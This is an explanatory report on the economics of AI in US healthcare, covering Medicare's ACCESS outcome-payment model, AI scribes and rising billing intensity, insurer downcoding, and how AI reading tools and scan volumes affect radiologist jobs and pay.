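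The main working example is ACCESS, a ten-year Medicare experiment that started in July 2026 with more than 150 organisations. They get a fixed annual sum for looking after a patient with a chronic condition, and can use whatever mix of staff and software they like. CMS has set these amounts:

| Conditions | First period | Follow-on period |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure, abnormal cholesterol, prediabetes or obesity | $360 | $180 |
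| Diabetes, chronic kidney disease or cardiovascular disease | $420 | $210 |
| Chronic musculoskeletal pain | $180 | None |
| Depression or anxiety | $180 | $90 |

CMS pays only half of the money in monthly instalments. It holds the rest until the end of the year, and an organisation can recover all of it only if at least half of its patients reach the required health target, according to Mondaq. For a patient with diabetes, the organisation gets $17.50 a month up front and up to the same amount later, which won't pay for much of a nurse's time. PHTI expects the low rates to push organisations towards automation, although the rules don't require AI.

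ACCESS deals with double payment more directly than SaMS does. An organisation can't also bill Medicare for individual services to the same patients during the care period, and CMS can reduce the organisation's payment if those patients get substitute care elsewhere. But ordinary clinics depend on that billing and have little reason to join, so PHTI expects mostly new companies to take part.

The new model keeps part of the old one. The patient's own doctor can bill up to about $100 a year per patient and track for reviewing updates and coordinating care, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. The full amount would add nearly a quarter to the cost of treating a diabetes patient in the first period and more than double the cost of treating depression in the follow-on period.

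CMS extended ACCESS to more chronic conditions in September (Landi, 2026, *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions*), and insurers covering 165 million Americans have promised to adopt something similar by 2028. It is too early to know whether ACCESS saves money. To become permanent, it must pass a kind of test that CAD never had to pass before it spread. It must either improve care without raising costs or cut costs without harming care, and Medicare's actuaries must certify the result (CMS, *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*).

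Paying for imaging AI in this way would be much harder. PHTI notes that paying for outcomes works only if a payer can measure the outcome and attribute it to the treatment. A blood pressure reading a few months later is a fair test of a blood pressure programme. The equivalent for mammography is the number of interval cancers, and the Swedish trial needed more than 100,000 women and two years of follow-up to compare those. At the Swedish rate without AI, a clinic that screens 10,000 women a year would expect about 18 interval cancers. Chance alone could easily make that 10 one year and 26 another, so a bonus for a low number would mostly reward luck.

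## AI note-taking and higher bills

Outside imaging, AI scribes have spread faster than any other AI tool, and every health system in the Duke survey was adopting them. A scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Medicare pays no fee for using one, so the payment problems of imaging software don't arise in the same way. Scribes can still raise what payers spend, because in the US the doctor's note is used to justify the bill.

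### From conversation to payment

AI note-taking software transcribes the conversation between doctor and patient, and a language model turns the transcript into a note with the patient's history, the examination and the plan. The doctor corrects the note and signs it. The clinic then picks a billing code that the note supports, and some of the software suggests one. Codes for an office visit run from level 1 to level 5. Since 2021 the level has depended mainly on how complex the doctor's decisions were, or on the total time spent on the visit. The insurer pays the fee for that level, normally without seeing the note.

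Suppose a patient with diabetes and high blood pressure comes in about a sore knee. The doctor also reviews both conditions and changes a drug, but writes up only the knee, so the note supports a level 3 bill. If an AI scribe records the whole conversation, the note for the same visit supports a level 4 bill.

*AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) lists 1.30 work RVUs for a level 3 visit and 2.80 for a level 5 visit. At Medicare's 2026 conversion factor of $33.40, the doctor's work is worth about $43 at level 3 and $94 at level 5, so each step up adds an average of $25. The practice-expense part of the fee usually rises too. The patient has received the same care, but coding intensity, the average complexity of what the clinic bills, has gone up.

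Hospital admissions work similarly. Insurers usually pay a fixed sum that depends on the patient's diagnosis group, and many groups have higher-paid tiers for patients with complications. One more diagnosis in the record can move a stay up a tier.

### Trials of time and burnout

AI scribes save doctors some time, but less than their popularity suggests. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Paul Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to use one of two scribes or to work as usual for two months from November 2024. Doctors with Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group, while those with Microsoft's DAX Copilot showed no significant change. Both scribe groups used the tools in only about a third of visits, so the saving per recorded visit may have been larger. Doctors also noticed clinically significant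 mistakes "occasionally", so they couldn't safely sign the drafts without reading them.

Burnout scores improved with both scribes, by nearly 3 points on a scale from 10 to 50. But the doctors knew whether they had a scribe, so some of the improvement may reflect their enthusiasm for it.

A second trial, at the University of Wisconsin, randomised 66 clinicians (UW Health, *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being*). Documentation time fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day, and clinicians reported less exhaustion (Consultant360, *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*). The vendor didn't fund the trial (Afshar and Baumann, 2026, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*).

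Saving a doctor 22 minutes a day is useful, but it doesn't reduce a clinic's payroll. Doctors write many of their notes at home in the evening, and the clinic pays them the same when they finish earlier. AI note-taking might save money if fewer burnt-out doctors resign, but neither trial ran long enough to show that.

Managers have therefore looked for other financial returns. In Advisory Board's *AI scribes can save providers time, but are the costs worth it?*, Mac Boyter of the research firm KLAS says executives at every health system tell him that clinicians love the tools, but "I need to see the money." The article also describes a medical information chief who first called scribes "magic" and now wants them to produce higher-paying billing codes.

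### Revenue at UCSF and elsewhere

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful published study of that revenue. It covers 1.2 million outpatient visits to 1,565 doctors at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), from January 2023 to April 2025. Of these doctors, 698 started using an AI scribe and 867 did not.

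The researchers compared the change in each adopter's billing after they got the scribe with the change among non-adopters over the same weeks. Doctors who had always billed more than their colleagues therefore don't distort the result, and neither do changes that affected the whole hospital. Before adoption, billing in the two groups had followed similar trends.

Doctors who adopted AI note-taking billed 1.81 more relative value units (RVUs) and saw 0.80 more patients a week than they otherwise would have. At Medicare's 2025 rates, the extra RVUs are worth $3,044 a year per doctor. Insurers did not deny a larger share of these doctors' claims.

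UCSF puts these gains at 5.8% for RVUs and 2.8% for visits. If adopters had only seen 2.8% more patients of the usual kind, their RVUs would also have risen by about 2.8%. RVUs rose by twice that because the average visit also generated 0.04 more RVUs. That increase could come from billing about one visit in 20 at the next level up, or from doctors using extra time to do more for each patient, such as a minor procedure. Billing data show the codes but not the care provided, so Holmgren and colleagues can't tell whether doctors did more or coded their work more fully. The doctors also chose whether to use a scribe, and those who did may already have been planning to take on more work.

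Providence, a health system in the western United States, found that RVUs rose while appointments per day did not change, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Providence Continues to Measure Impact of Ambient AI on Its Clinicians*. Providence's researchers suggest that doctors were providing more services per patient, including laboratory tests, imaging and referrals. If so, radiology departments are doing some of the extra work.

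Aslim and colleagues report a much larger effect at a hospital network that gave the scribe to 1,868 doctors in stages. They say work RVUs rose about 20%, but their figures show a rise of 35 a month on an average of 226.8, which is about 15%. Doctors saw five or six more patients a month. Six more visits would add only about 17 RVUs even if all were level 5, so at least half of the gain must come from something else.

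The paper argues that the shift towards complex visits reflects care that doctors really delivered, because the scribe records each visit more completely. That may be true, but the paper doesn't test this assumption. Even if it is true, the payer would be paying more for care that patients were already getting.

Estimates of the extra revenue vary widely. A study of five academic medical centres, which Advisory Board also describes, found an extra $167 a month per clinician. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026), an article on a report by PHTI, states that one system took in $1,004 more a month per provider. A vendor advertises an extra $13,000 a year.

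| Where | Extra revenue per clinician per year |
|---|---|
| Five academic centres | about $2,000 |
| UCSF | $3,044 |
| One system in PHTI's report | about $12,000 |
| A vendor's claim | $13,000 |

UCSF's figure uses Medicare prices, and commercial insurers generally pay more, which could explain part of the gap. Vendors also have an incentive to advertise their most successful customers. The two lower figures come from comparisons with clinicians who didn't use a scribe, so they are probably the better guide to what a typical hospital would gain.

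### What the claims data show

In March 2026, two companies published analyses of insurance claims that looked for the same effect across many hospitals. One company, Blue Health Intelligence, is the data partner of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, whose member insurers cover about a third of Americans. Those insurers have an interest in the result because they would pay less if hospitals coded less intensively.

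Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, examined the insurers' claims for hospital admissions from April 2022 to March 2025. They calculated what the insurers would have spent in 2024–25 if the share of admissions in the higher-paid tiers had stayed at its 2022–23 level. Inpatient costs per member rose by about 9% from 2023 to 2024, and the researchers attribute roughly a fifth of that rise to more intensive coding without more care.

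Their main example is anaemia from blood loss after childbirth, which can move a maternity stay into a higher tier. They divided hospitals by how fast this diagnosis had grown:

| Share of maternity admissions | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growth hospitals: anaemia diagnosis | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Fast-growth hospitals: blood transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals: anaemia diagnosis | 7.9% | 8.2% |
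| Other hospitals: blood transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

At the fast-growth hospitals, anaemia diagnoses tripled while transfusions hardly rose. The extra diagnoses could still be real, because doctors can treat milder anaemia with iron. These hospitals also started at half the rate of the others, so the first part of the rise may have been catching up, but they then went well past the others. An audit at one hospital system gives stronger evidence of false diagnoses. The diagnosis had gone from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity admissions there, and the insurer's reviewers found that fewer than 20% of the cases they checked met the clinical criteria.

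The evidence that coding has become more intensive is much stronger than the evidence that AI is responsible. Wennberg and colleagues infer AI's role from the timing and concentration of the growth, and from press releases in which vendors and hospitals announced AI projects. Digital Health Insights points out that they don't identify which AI tools, if any, the hospitals used. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* reports that one hospital's complexity rating rose by 6.7% after it announced a switch to AI, compared with 0.9% at others in its state, but that hospital's rating could have risen for other reasons. Federal inspectors found that coding intensity was already rising in Medicare admissions from 2014 to 2019, before these tools existed.

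The figures that made the headlines have even weaker support. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association wrote in *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Costs* that AI-enabled coding "may be tied" to roughly $663 million of inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending. The association gives no method for either number. Neither appears in the paper by Wennberg and colleagues, which covers only inpatient claims and so can't be the basis for the outpatient estimate. LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that in September the association published a newer estimate of $942 million over two years.

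*Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, by the market research firm Trilliant Health, covers office and outpatient visits at six large health systems that had publicly announced they were using AI scribes. From 2018 to 2024, the share of visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and by 7 to 12 points for established ones. Trilliant puts the price difference between neighbouring levels at $10 to $40. A system that moved 10% of its million annual visits up a level would therefore collect an extra $1 million to $4 million.

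Trilliant links the increases to AI because all six systems adopted it. But the study has no comparison group, and scribes only became common towards the end of the period. The rules for choosing a visit's level also changed in 2021, which could have raised levels everywhere. An earlier Trilliant analysis suggests that levels did rise more widely. Nationally, the share of established patients' visits to doctors' offices billed at level 4 rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023, nearly as large an increase as the smallest among the six systems.

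### Did doctors use to bill too little?

Trilliant thinks the most likely explanation for the rise is that doctors had been under-coding, or billing for less than the rules allowed. Bobby DuPre, who oversees clinical software at a health system in the southern United States, told Advisory Board that burnt-out doctors often write the bare minimum, which typically supports level 3. Others bill low because they fear prosecution for overcharging the government. In the Wisconsin trial, AI-drafted notes had more accurate diagnosis codes, which offers some support for Trilliant's explanation.

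Hospitals also say their patients are sicker. According to the American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026), a standard measure of how ill hospital patients are rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024, partly because simpler cases moved to outpatient care. However, hospitals calculate that measure from the same diagnosis codes that are in dispute, which weakens this evidence.

Nobody has shown fraud, and Trilliant also argues that it is unlikely because doctors or vendors at unrelated health systems would have had to conspire. But overcharging doesn't require a conspiracy. If a popular scribe tends to suggest the higher code in borderline cases, and tired doctors accept it, bills will rise at every hospital that uses it. Allison Oakes, Trilliant's chief research officer, told LaPointe in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity, reimbursement* that the effect depends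 on how companies tune their tools.

The payer's bill goes up even if every new code is correct. According to Trang (2026), PHTI director Pearson recalls that insurers, investors and providers at a private meeting all agreed that scribes were increasing coding intensity. They disagree about whether the old bills or the new ones are the right price for a visit. Either way, a patient with a high deductible pays part of the increase.

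Recordings from AI scribes could settle some of this argument. An auditor can compare what the doctor and patient said with the note and the billing code, which was impossible when the doctor's note was the only record. However, the network that Aslim and colleagues studied keeps its recordings for only 30 days. According to McDill (2026), a University of Minnesota team is using national Medicare claims to separate the effect of extra visits from that of fuller coding, and the work is due to finish in December 2026.

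### How insurers are responding

Some insurers have already begun paying less for some visits billed at high levels. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) report in *Policy brief* that in October 2025 Cigna began automatically paying many level 4 and level 5 claims one level lower unless the documentation clearly supported the higher level. Aetna's Medicaid plan in Kentucky has a similar programme. Advisory Board, which belongs to the health-services company Optum, estimates that such programmes cut payment by an average of $50 a visit. That is much more than the roughly $1.30 that a scribe added to the average UCSF visit, but insurers make the cut only on the visits they select.

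The hospital association complains that insurers often make these cuts without reading the medical record, then reverse many of them on appeal. It also accuses insurers of inconsistency, because extra diagnoses increase their own income in Medicare Advantage, where the government pays private insurers more for sicker members. The association cites an official estimate that such coding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments in 2025. The insurers' record in Medicare Advantage is a good reason not to treat either side as a neutral judge of coding, though it doesn't make hospitals' bills accurate.

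Insurers can also cut their rates for everyone. Dai and colleagues expect this to erode the early gains from scribes and to hurt clinics that adopt late or not at all, which would get the lower rates without having had the extra revenue.

AI is also changing prior authorisation, in which a doctor must get the insurer's approval before giving certain treatments. Providers use AI to write the requests, and insurers use it to assess them. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) brought both sides together in January 2026 for a workshop that led to its report *Administrative AI Current Use and Potential Impact* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *AI speeds up prior auth, coding while driving higher costs* reports that participants described more transactions and back-and-forth "bot wars". Individual requests may be quicker and cheaper to handle, but PHTI found no evidence that the average cost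 per claim falls once the price of the AI is included.

Nobody has published a total for what this contest between clinics and insurers costs. In a made-up example, a clinic's AI scribe moves 100 visits up one billing level, which adds $2,500 to the clinic's bills. The insurer's software moves 60 of them back down, which recovers $1,500. The clinic appeals 30 of those at $20 each in staff time and wins 20, worth $500. The insurer ends up paying $1,500 more than before for the same care, and the clinic has spent $600 of that on appeals. Both have also paid for software, and the insurer has paid staff to handle the appeals.

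A large hospital system can spread those costs over thousands of doctors. A small practice with no scribe may be worse off, because a doctor who provided a level 4 visit but wrote a note with little detail has little evidence to send with an appeal. This gives the practice a strong reason to buy a scribe, even if its doctors were happy writing their own notes.

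## Scan volumes, radiologist jobs and pay

If Providence's doctors did order more imaging once they had AI scribes, AI is making work for radiologists in one part of the hospital while saving them time in another. The net effect on jobs follows from a simple identity:

N = V × t / H

A health service needs N = Vt/H full-time radiologists, where V is the number of scans a year, t is the average hours of radiologists' work per scan, and H is the hours each radiologist works in a year. All of a radiologist's work counts towards t, including meetings and procedures. For example, a hypothetical hospital group that does a million scans a year needs 100 radiologists if each scan takes 0.2 hours of radiologists' work and each radiologist works 2,000 hours a year.

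Reading is about 36% of a radiologist's work, according to the Vancouver study. If AI cuts reading time by 15%, roughly what Northwestern's drafts saved on X-rays, radiologist time per scan (t) falls by 5.4% (0.15 × 0.36) and the group needs 94.6 radiologists instead of 100. It needs 100 again once the number of scans rises by 5.7% (1 ÷ 0.946 = 1.057). If AI cuts reading by 44%, as in the Swedish screening trial, t falls by 15.8% and scans have to rise by 18.8% before the group needs 100 again. Most departments would save less than 44%, because they don't have an extra reader to drop, as the Swedish programme did.

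The result depends heavily on how much of the job is reading. These are the increases in scans that would keep the number of radiologists the same:

| Cut in reading time | If reading is 36% of the work | If reading is 90% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5.7% | 16% |
| 44% | 18.8% | 66% |
| 100% | 56% | 900% |

Radiologists who read scans remotely all day are closer to the right-hand column. If AI took over all reading, they would have only a tenth of their work left, and no plausible growth in scanning would make up for the loss.

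For the average radiologist using today's tools, scan volumes need to grow only a little to offset the reading time saved. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a study in which American radiology caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. At that pace, growth in scans would offset a 15% cut in reading time in under two years, and a 44% cut in about five.

The calculation assumes that the rest of the job takes as long per scan as before. Herpfer, the economist who expects the job to last until AI can do all of it, thinks radiologists will spend more time on their other tasks. In that case t doesn't fall and nobody's job is at risk, even with no extra scans. But Medicare pays for the reading and the report, so an American practice has little financial reason to let its radiologists spend all the saved time on meetings and conversations.

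### Why the number of scans grows

Population growth is projected to add more CT scans than ageing, the cause people usually mention first. Diagnostic Imaging's *Forecasting Supply and Demand in Radiology in 2055* describes a projection in which the number of CT scans rises by 25.1% over about 30 years, with population growth contributing 17.1 percentage points and ageing 6.2. Older people have more scans, but a population ages slowly. *National trends in advanced outpatient diagnostic imaging utilization* (Lang, Huang and colleagues, 2013) reports that, in a national survey covering 2000 to 2009, Americans over 65 had about 240 outpatient visits with an MRI or CT scan per 1,000 people a year, compared with 72 among those aged 18 to 44.

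That projection applies 2022 scanning rates to the future population, so it leaves out any increase in how often doctors scan similar patients. The projected growth is about 0.75% a year, less than a quarter of the recent growth in caseloads. At that rate, it would take more than 20 years to make up for a 44% cut in reading time. Radiologists' jobs therefore depend much less on the ageing of the population than on whether doctors keep finding reasons to scan each patient more often.

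Scan volumes can also grow because doctors find new uses for scans. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gives the example of whole-body CT after an accident, which doctors reserved for exceptional cases until the early 2000s. It became a common choice as scans and results got faster.

Scan use also depends on who pays. In the survey that Lang and colleagues analysed, the odds of having an outpatient MRI or CT were 1.6 times as high for people with private insurance as for the uninsured, and 2.7 times as high for people on Medicare, after adjusting for age and other differences. Insured patients pay only part of the price, so they have less reason to refuse a scan.

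Doctors may also order more scans when they earn money from interpreting them. Imaging Technology News' *Study Reveals Higher Imaging Use When Ordering Clinicians Interpret Their Own Imaging* (2026) reports that, across 24.2 million Medicare office visits, the odds of a scan after the visit were 188% higher when the clinician who ordered it also interpreted it. If 10% of visits led to a scan when a radiologist interpreted it, that increase in odds would raise the share to about 24%. The study was done by the Neiman Institute, the research arm of the American College of Radiology, and radiologists have an interest in keeping other doctors out of imaging. Doctors who see many patients in need of a scan are also more likely to learn to read them, so the fee can't explain the whole gap.

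If AI software helps orthopaedic surgeons and family doctors read their own scans, the total number of scans could rise quickly while radiologists read fewer. The V in the identity counts only the scans that reach a radiologist.

Imaging also rose sharply between 1997 and 2006 among 377,000 patients of a managed-care plan in Washington state, according to UCSF's *Study finds rise in rate of diagnostic imaging in managed care* (2008). Managed-care plans try to limit the use of services, so doctors there seem to have had reasons besides payment per scan to order more scans.

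Hinton and Quiroz-Gutierrez both say that doctors order more imaging because AI makes it faster and cheaper. National data on waiting times are evidence against this explanation for the past few years. For Medicare outpatients, the time between a scan and its reading rose by 177% from 2014 to 2024, according to Imaging Technology News' *Study Reveals Imaging Interpretation Turnaround Time Continues to Rise* (2026). Nearly all of that increase came between 2022 and 2024, when AI was spreading. Doctors ordered more scans even though patients were waiting longer for results.

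AI may have shortened waits in emergency departments, which those data don't cover. Faster results could also raise demand. But a backlog adds work only until it is cleared. If a department has 5,000 unread scans and AI lets it read an extra 100 a day, it clears the backlog in 50 days. After that, its radiologists have spare time unless more scans arrive.

### The change from film to digital images

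The best-known precedent is the move from film to digital image archives, mostly in the 1990s and 2000s. Radiologists no longer had to wait for someone to find and hang the films, and they could scroll through a CT scan instead of looking back and forth across a sheet of film.

Many radiologists got much faster after hospitals adopted PACS, which store and display scans digitally. Works in Progress cites a study at Vancouver General Hospital in which productivity rose by 27% for X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. AuntMinnie's *PACS boosts productivity, reporting times* describes a London hospital where the number of films each radiologist reported rose from about 337 to 407 a month. But researchers who compared two large American hospitals found no effect on output at New York University's, according to Health Imaging's *PACS deployment powers productivity improvement*.

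Yee reports in *PACS drives 70% growth in radiologist productivity, study finds* that, nationally, the average full-time radiologist handled 34% more procedures in 2006–07 than in 1991–92. Output measured in RVUs rose more, by 70%, because CT and MRI scans, which carry more RVUs than X-rays, made up a larger share of the work. Counting scans alone can therefore understate radiologists' workload. In the identity, a shift from X-rays to CT can raise t even if every kind of scan takes less time than before.

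Demand also grew. According to Works in Progress, imaging per insured American rose by 60% from 2000 to 2008, and no radiologists lost their jobs to the new systems. People who expect AI to create work for radiologists often end their account at this point.

But by 2007 the shortage of radiologists had become a surplus. Yee (2010), in *Radiologists want more work, study suggests*, describes a survey in which 20% of radiologists wanted more work and 10% wanted less, whereas the two groups were about equal in 2003. The average respondent wanted 65 more hours of work a year. The researchers attributed this to radiologists' productivity growing faster than their workload. Only a fifth of those invited replied, and the surplus was mild, since the researchers didn't think that radiologists were unemployed. Still, it shows that productivity can grow faster than workload even during a boom in imaging.

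The imaging boom ended in the late 2000s. Lang and colleagues found that outpatient visits with an MRI or CT rose from 64.3 per 1,000 people in 2000 to 112.6 in 2005, but to only 119.6 in 2008, and fell to 109.1 in 2009. AuntMinnie's *CT bucks trend of flat imaging use rates* reports that imaging of all kinds rose from 3,873 scans per 1,000 Medicare enrollees in 2003 to 4,422 in 2008, then fell to 3,410 in 2016. Hospitals kept their digital systems throughout, so the technology can't have been the only thing driving demand.

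Comparisons between hospitals give mixed evidence on how much of the boom in scans came from the switch from film to digital imaging. At a veterans' hospital in Baltimore, scans per patient grew much faster after the switch than at a similar hospital in Philadelphia that kept film. Collin, Reeves and colleagues (2008), in *Implementation of computerised physician order entry (CPOE) and picture archiving and communication*, compared an English hospital trust that went digital with three that mostly had not. The share of inpatients who had a CT scan grew more slowly at the digital trust, and doctors repeated fewer X-rays on outpatients. But repeat CT scans of inpatients doubled there. Outpatient CT also rose sharply, but so did outpatient CT at one of the other trusts.

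American doctors had other reasons to order more scans in those years. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the share of Medicare's imaging spending that went to doctors' own offices rose from 58% to 64% between 2000 and 2006. In 2006 that spending ranged from $62 per patient in Vermont to $472 in Florida. Scanner ownership and local habits probably explain more of this nearly eightfold difference than digital archives do.

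Digital imaging also helped the technologists who take the scans. Reiner, Siegel and Scanlon (2002), in *Changes in technologist productivity*, found that technologists at a hospital with a digital archive did 34% more examinations each than the national standard for film. A department could therefore produce more scans as well as read them faster. AI that only reads scans doesn't speed up technologists, so it should raise volume less than digital imaging did.

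The precedent of digital archives, including the 2007 surplus, is a fair guide to assistive AI but a poor one to autonomous AI, which would read scans itself, something an archive could never do.

### Is imaging still growing?

The decline after 2008 is part of a current dispute over whether the United States needs more radiologists. In April 2026 the Harvard economist David Cutler and a doctoral student, Lev Klarnet, argued in *JAMA Health Forum* that falling use of imaging had let the country meet demand without more of them. Radiology Business' *Harvard economist claims imaging volumes are falling, blunting need for more radiologists* contrasts their argument with other research, including an estimate that caseloads had risen 31% since 2018 and a finding that emergency departments had greatly increased their use of CT since 2013.

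The Neiman Institute published a rebuttal in October. *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce* (Gonzalez, 2026) explains that Cutler and Klarnet relied heavily on data that stop in 2016, and that Medicare changed how it counted some scans during that period. CT and MRI use has grown substantially since then, and radiologists' workload, measured in RVUs, has reached record levels. The institute has an interest in showing that radiologists are scarce, but it has credible support from Vijay Rao, a co-author of the main study that Cutler and Klarnet cite. Rao says the study shouldn't be read as evidence about demand today.

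Cutler and Klarnet seem to be right about 2008 to 2016 and wrong about the years since. Their account still shows that imaging can decline for years without any change in the number of sick people. They suggest that stricter insurers, new payment rules and doctors' worries about unnecessary scans may have caused the slowdown. If something similar happened while AI was cutting reading time (t), scan volume (V) would fall at the same time.

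### Radiologists, vacancies and pay

The number of American radiologists has grown only a little faster than the population. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports an August 2026 study by Yale researchers, who counted 34,328 practising radiologists in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022. The total rose by 12%, and the number per 100,000 people rose from 11.1 to 11.5. A 2026 overview from the American College of Radiology gives a larger increase over a shorter period, 17.3% between 2014 and 2023.

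Training has expanded faster. The Yale team found that residency positions rose by a third, from 1,090 in 2010 to 1,449 in 2025, but many of the doctors in the newest positions have yet to qualify. More radiologists are also leaving the workforce each year. The share rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022, according to the American College of Radiology. With about 38,000 radiologists, that is a rise from roughly 420 departures a year to 960, which offsets much of what the training programmes add.

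Fear of AI doesn't yet seem to have reduced the number of radiology trainees. According to Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?*, diagnostic radiology offered 1,241 positions in the 2026 match, the system that assigns American medical graduates to residencies. That was 31 more than in 2025, and 97.6% of the 2026 positions were filled. The number of applicants has fallen since 2023, when it peaked, which may partly reflect worries about AI. But while nearly every position fills, the number of trainees depends on how many positions are offered.

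Employers are struggling to hire. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open job postings for radiologists, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days, according to figures Quiroz-Gutierrez cites from the recruiting site RadBoard. These figures may count some vacancies twice, since an employer and a recruiter may both advertise the same job. In a 2023 survey, 69% of radiologists called their organisation understaffed, up from 67% the year before, according to Radiology Business' *‘Understaffing is ubiquitous’ in radiology, according to new ACR/RBMA workforce survey*.

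Pay has risen accordingly. Radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to a Medscape survey that Quiroz-Gutierrez also cites. Works in Progress gives a slightly older average of $520,000, more than 48% above the 2015 average before adjusting for inflation. The average maximum salary in job listings was $672,000, according to an April 2026 analysis in AuntMinnie's *Radiologist job listing analysis reveals employer patterns*, though this figure measures advertised pay rather than earnings.

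Part of the increase in pay is for extra work. Each radiologist reads more scans because caseloads have grown faster than the number of radiologists. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who co-founded the software company Rad AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that radiologists have more studies to read every year while the payment keeps going down, and that they burn out. A radiologist who read 20% more scans at 5% lower fees would still earn 14% more.

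Forecasters expect the shortage of radiologists to continue. In December 2025 the federal Health Resources and Services Administration projected that supply would cover 90% of demand in 2038, according to the American College of Radiology. The college's own institute expects the number of radiologists to grow by 20.9% by 2055 if they keep leaving the workforce at the recent rate. It expects scan volumes to grow by between 17% (MRI) and 25% (CT) over the same period, and concludes that the shortage will change little.

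AI could easily upset that balance. If 20.9% more radiologists each spent 5.4% less time per scan, they could handle about 28% more scans, which is more than the institute projects for CT. With the 15.8% saving, they could handle 44% more. Some departments may be struggling to hire this year, but the gap between shortage and surplus is small compared with the savings AI developers are aiming for.

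### Technologists

Technologists, whom reading software doesn't replace, are scarce well beyond the Bay Area. Imaging Technology News' *ASRT Survey* (2025) reports these shares of posts that employers were trying to fill:

| Type of work | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CT | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| MRI | 16.2% | 17.4% |
| X-ray | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Mammography | 13.6% | 11.4% |

The CT figure is a record. Only 2.6% of the managers who received the survey completed it, and those with vacancies may have been more likely to respond, so the true vacancy rates could be lower.

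According to Jones, technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area earn a median of about $142,000, and employers there made roughly one hire for every four job postings over the past year. About a fifth of the area's technologists are 55 or older, and many of them will retire within a decade.

According to an article from the American College of Radiology, practices that ignore this shortage risk "solving one bottleneck by creating another." The shortage also weakens the argument that extra scans will protect radiologists' jobs. Once AI has cleared the queue of unread scans, a lack of technologists could stop V from growing while t kept falling. Radiologists would then have less work, while technologists would have secure jobs and rising pay.

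### When automating part of a job creates more of it

Economists have a standard explanation for why automation can increase employment. When a machine makes one part of a service cheaper, the whole service gets cheaper and customers buy more of it. The tasks the machine can't do become the bottleneck, so employers need more people for those tasks and pay them more. Herpfer gives the example of accountants. After spreadsheets took over their arithmetic, they did well because clients wanted more of their advice.

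When a service needs less labour and its price falls, total employment grows only if sales rise enough to offset the labour saved. Suppose the price and the labour needed for each unit of the service both fall by 10%. Total employment then grows if sales rise by more than about 11% (0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1) and shrinks if they rise by less. Economists call demand elastic in the first case and inelastic in the second.

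Lower prices alone are unlikely to increase demand for scans enough to keep every radiologist busy, because the radiologist's work is only part of the price. If that work made up a quarter of the price, a share chosen only for illustration, and the payer received the whole benefit of a 15.8% saving in it, a scan would be only 4% cheaper. The number of scans would have to rise by 18.8%, which would be an extraordinary response to such a small price cut.

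Shorter waits could still increase demand for scans, as they may have done after digitisation. Doctors might order a scan that they would have skipped if the result took a week. This effect is limited because waits can't fall below zero. Cutting a wait from one hour to one minute would probably change few decisions, even if cutting it from two days to one hour had changed many.

For radiologists to benefit from being the bottleneck, the tasks that remain must also require a radiologist. Needle procedures do, but a nurse could explain a routine result to a patient, and a technologist with good software might choose the scanning settings. If AI reads the scans and cheaper staff do much of the remaining work, radiologists' pay could fall even while the number of people working in imaging rises.

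Automation can also continue, with each step making the remaining human tasks more valuable until software takes over those as well. Herpfer's reassurance applies to the middle of this process, when software does some tasks and people do the rest. Works in Progress cites content moderation as an example of what can happen near the end, with machines making 94% of the decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram.

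### Does the boom show that AI doesn't threaten jobs?

Radiologists are clearly thriving, but it is doubtful that AI is the reason. Many people nonetheless now treat radiology as proof that AI creates work instead of destroying it.

Much of the growth in demand started before AI could have caused it. CT use among Medicare patients began to rise in 2012, when few hospitals had modern imaging AI. Even in 2025, only about 30% of American radiologists used AI routinely, and mostly for narrow tasks. Such limited use can't account for a rise of 25% to 31% in caseloads. Radiologists would probably have had a very good decade without AI, so their success is weak evidence of its effect on jobs.

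A shortage can also hide jobs lost to AI. Suppose, in line with the federal forecast, that a region has 100 radiologists but needs 111. A 5.4% saving in time per scan lowers the need to 105. Six jobs have disappeared, but they were vacancies, so no working radiologist has been replaced and nobody notices the loss. The region is still short of radiologists, and pay keeps rising.

With a saving of 15.8%, however, the same region needs 94 radiologists and has six too many. The shortage becomes a surplus when AI cuts reading time by about 28%. Northwestern's drafts already saved nearly a quarter of the time spent on CT reports, and radiologists in the RADAR study were 30.7% faster with AI. Those results came from particular tools used on particular scans, and getting similar savings on all scans in every hospital would take years. But employment data could look healthy until shortly before a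 surplus appeared. As in 2007, there would probably be fewer openings and radiologists who want more work, rather than mass dismissals. Doctors finishing their training would be affected most.

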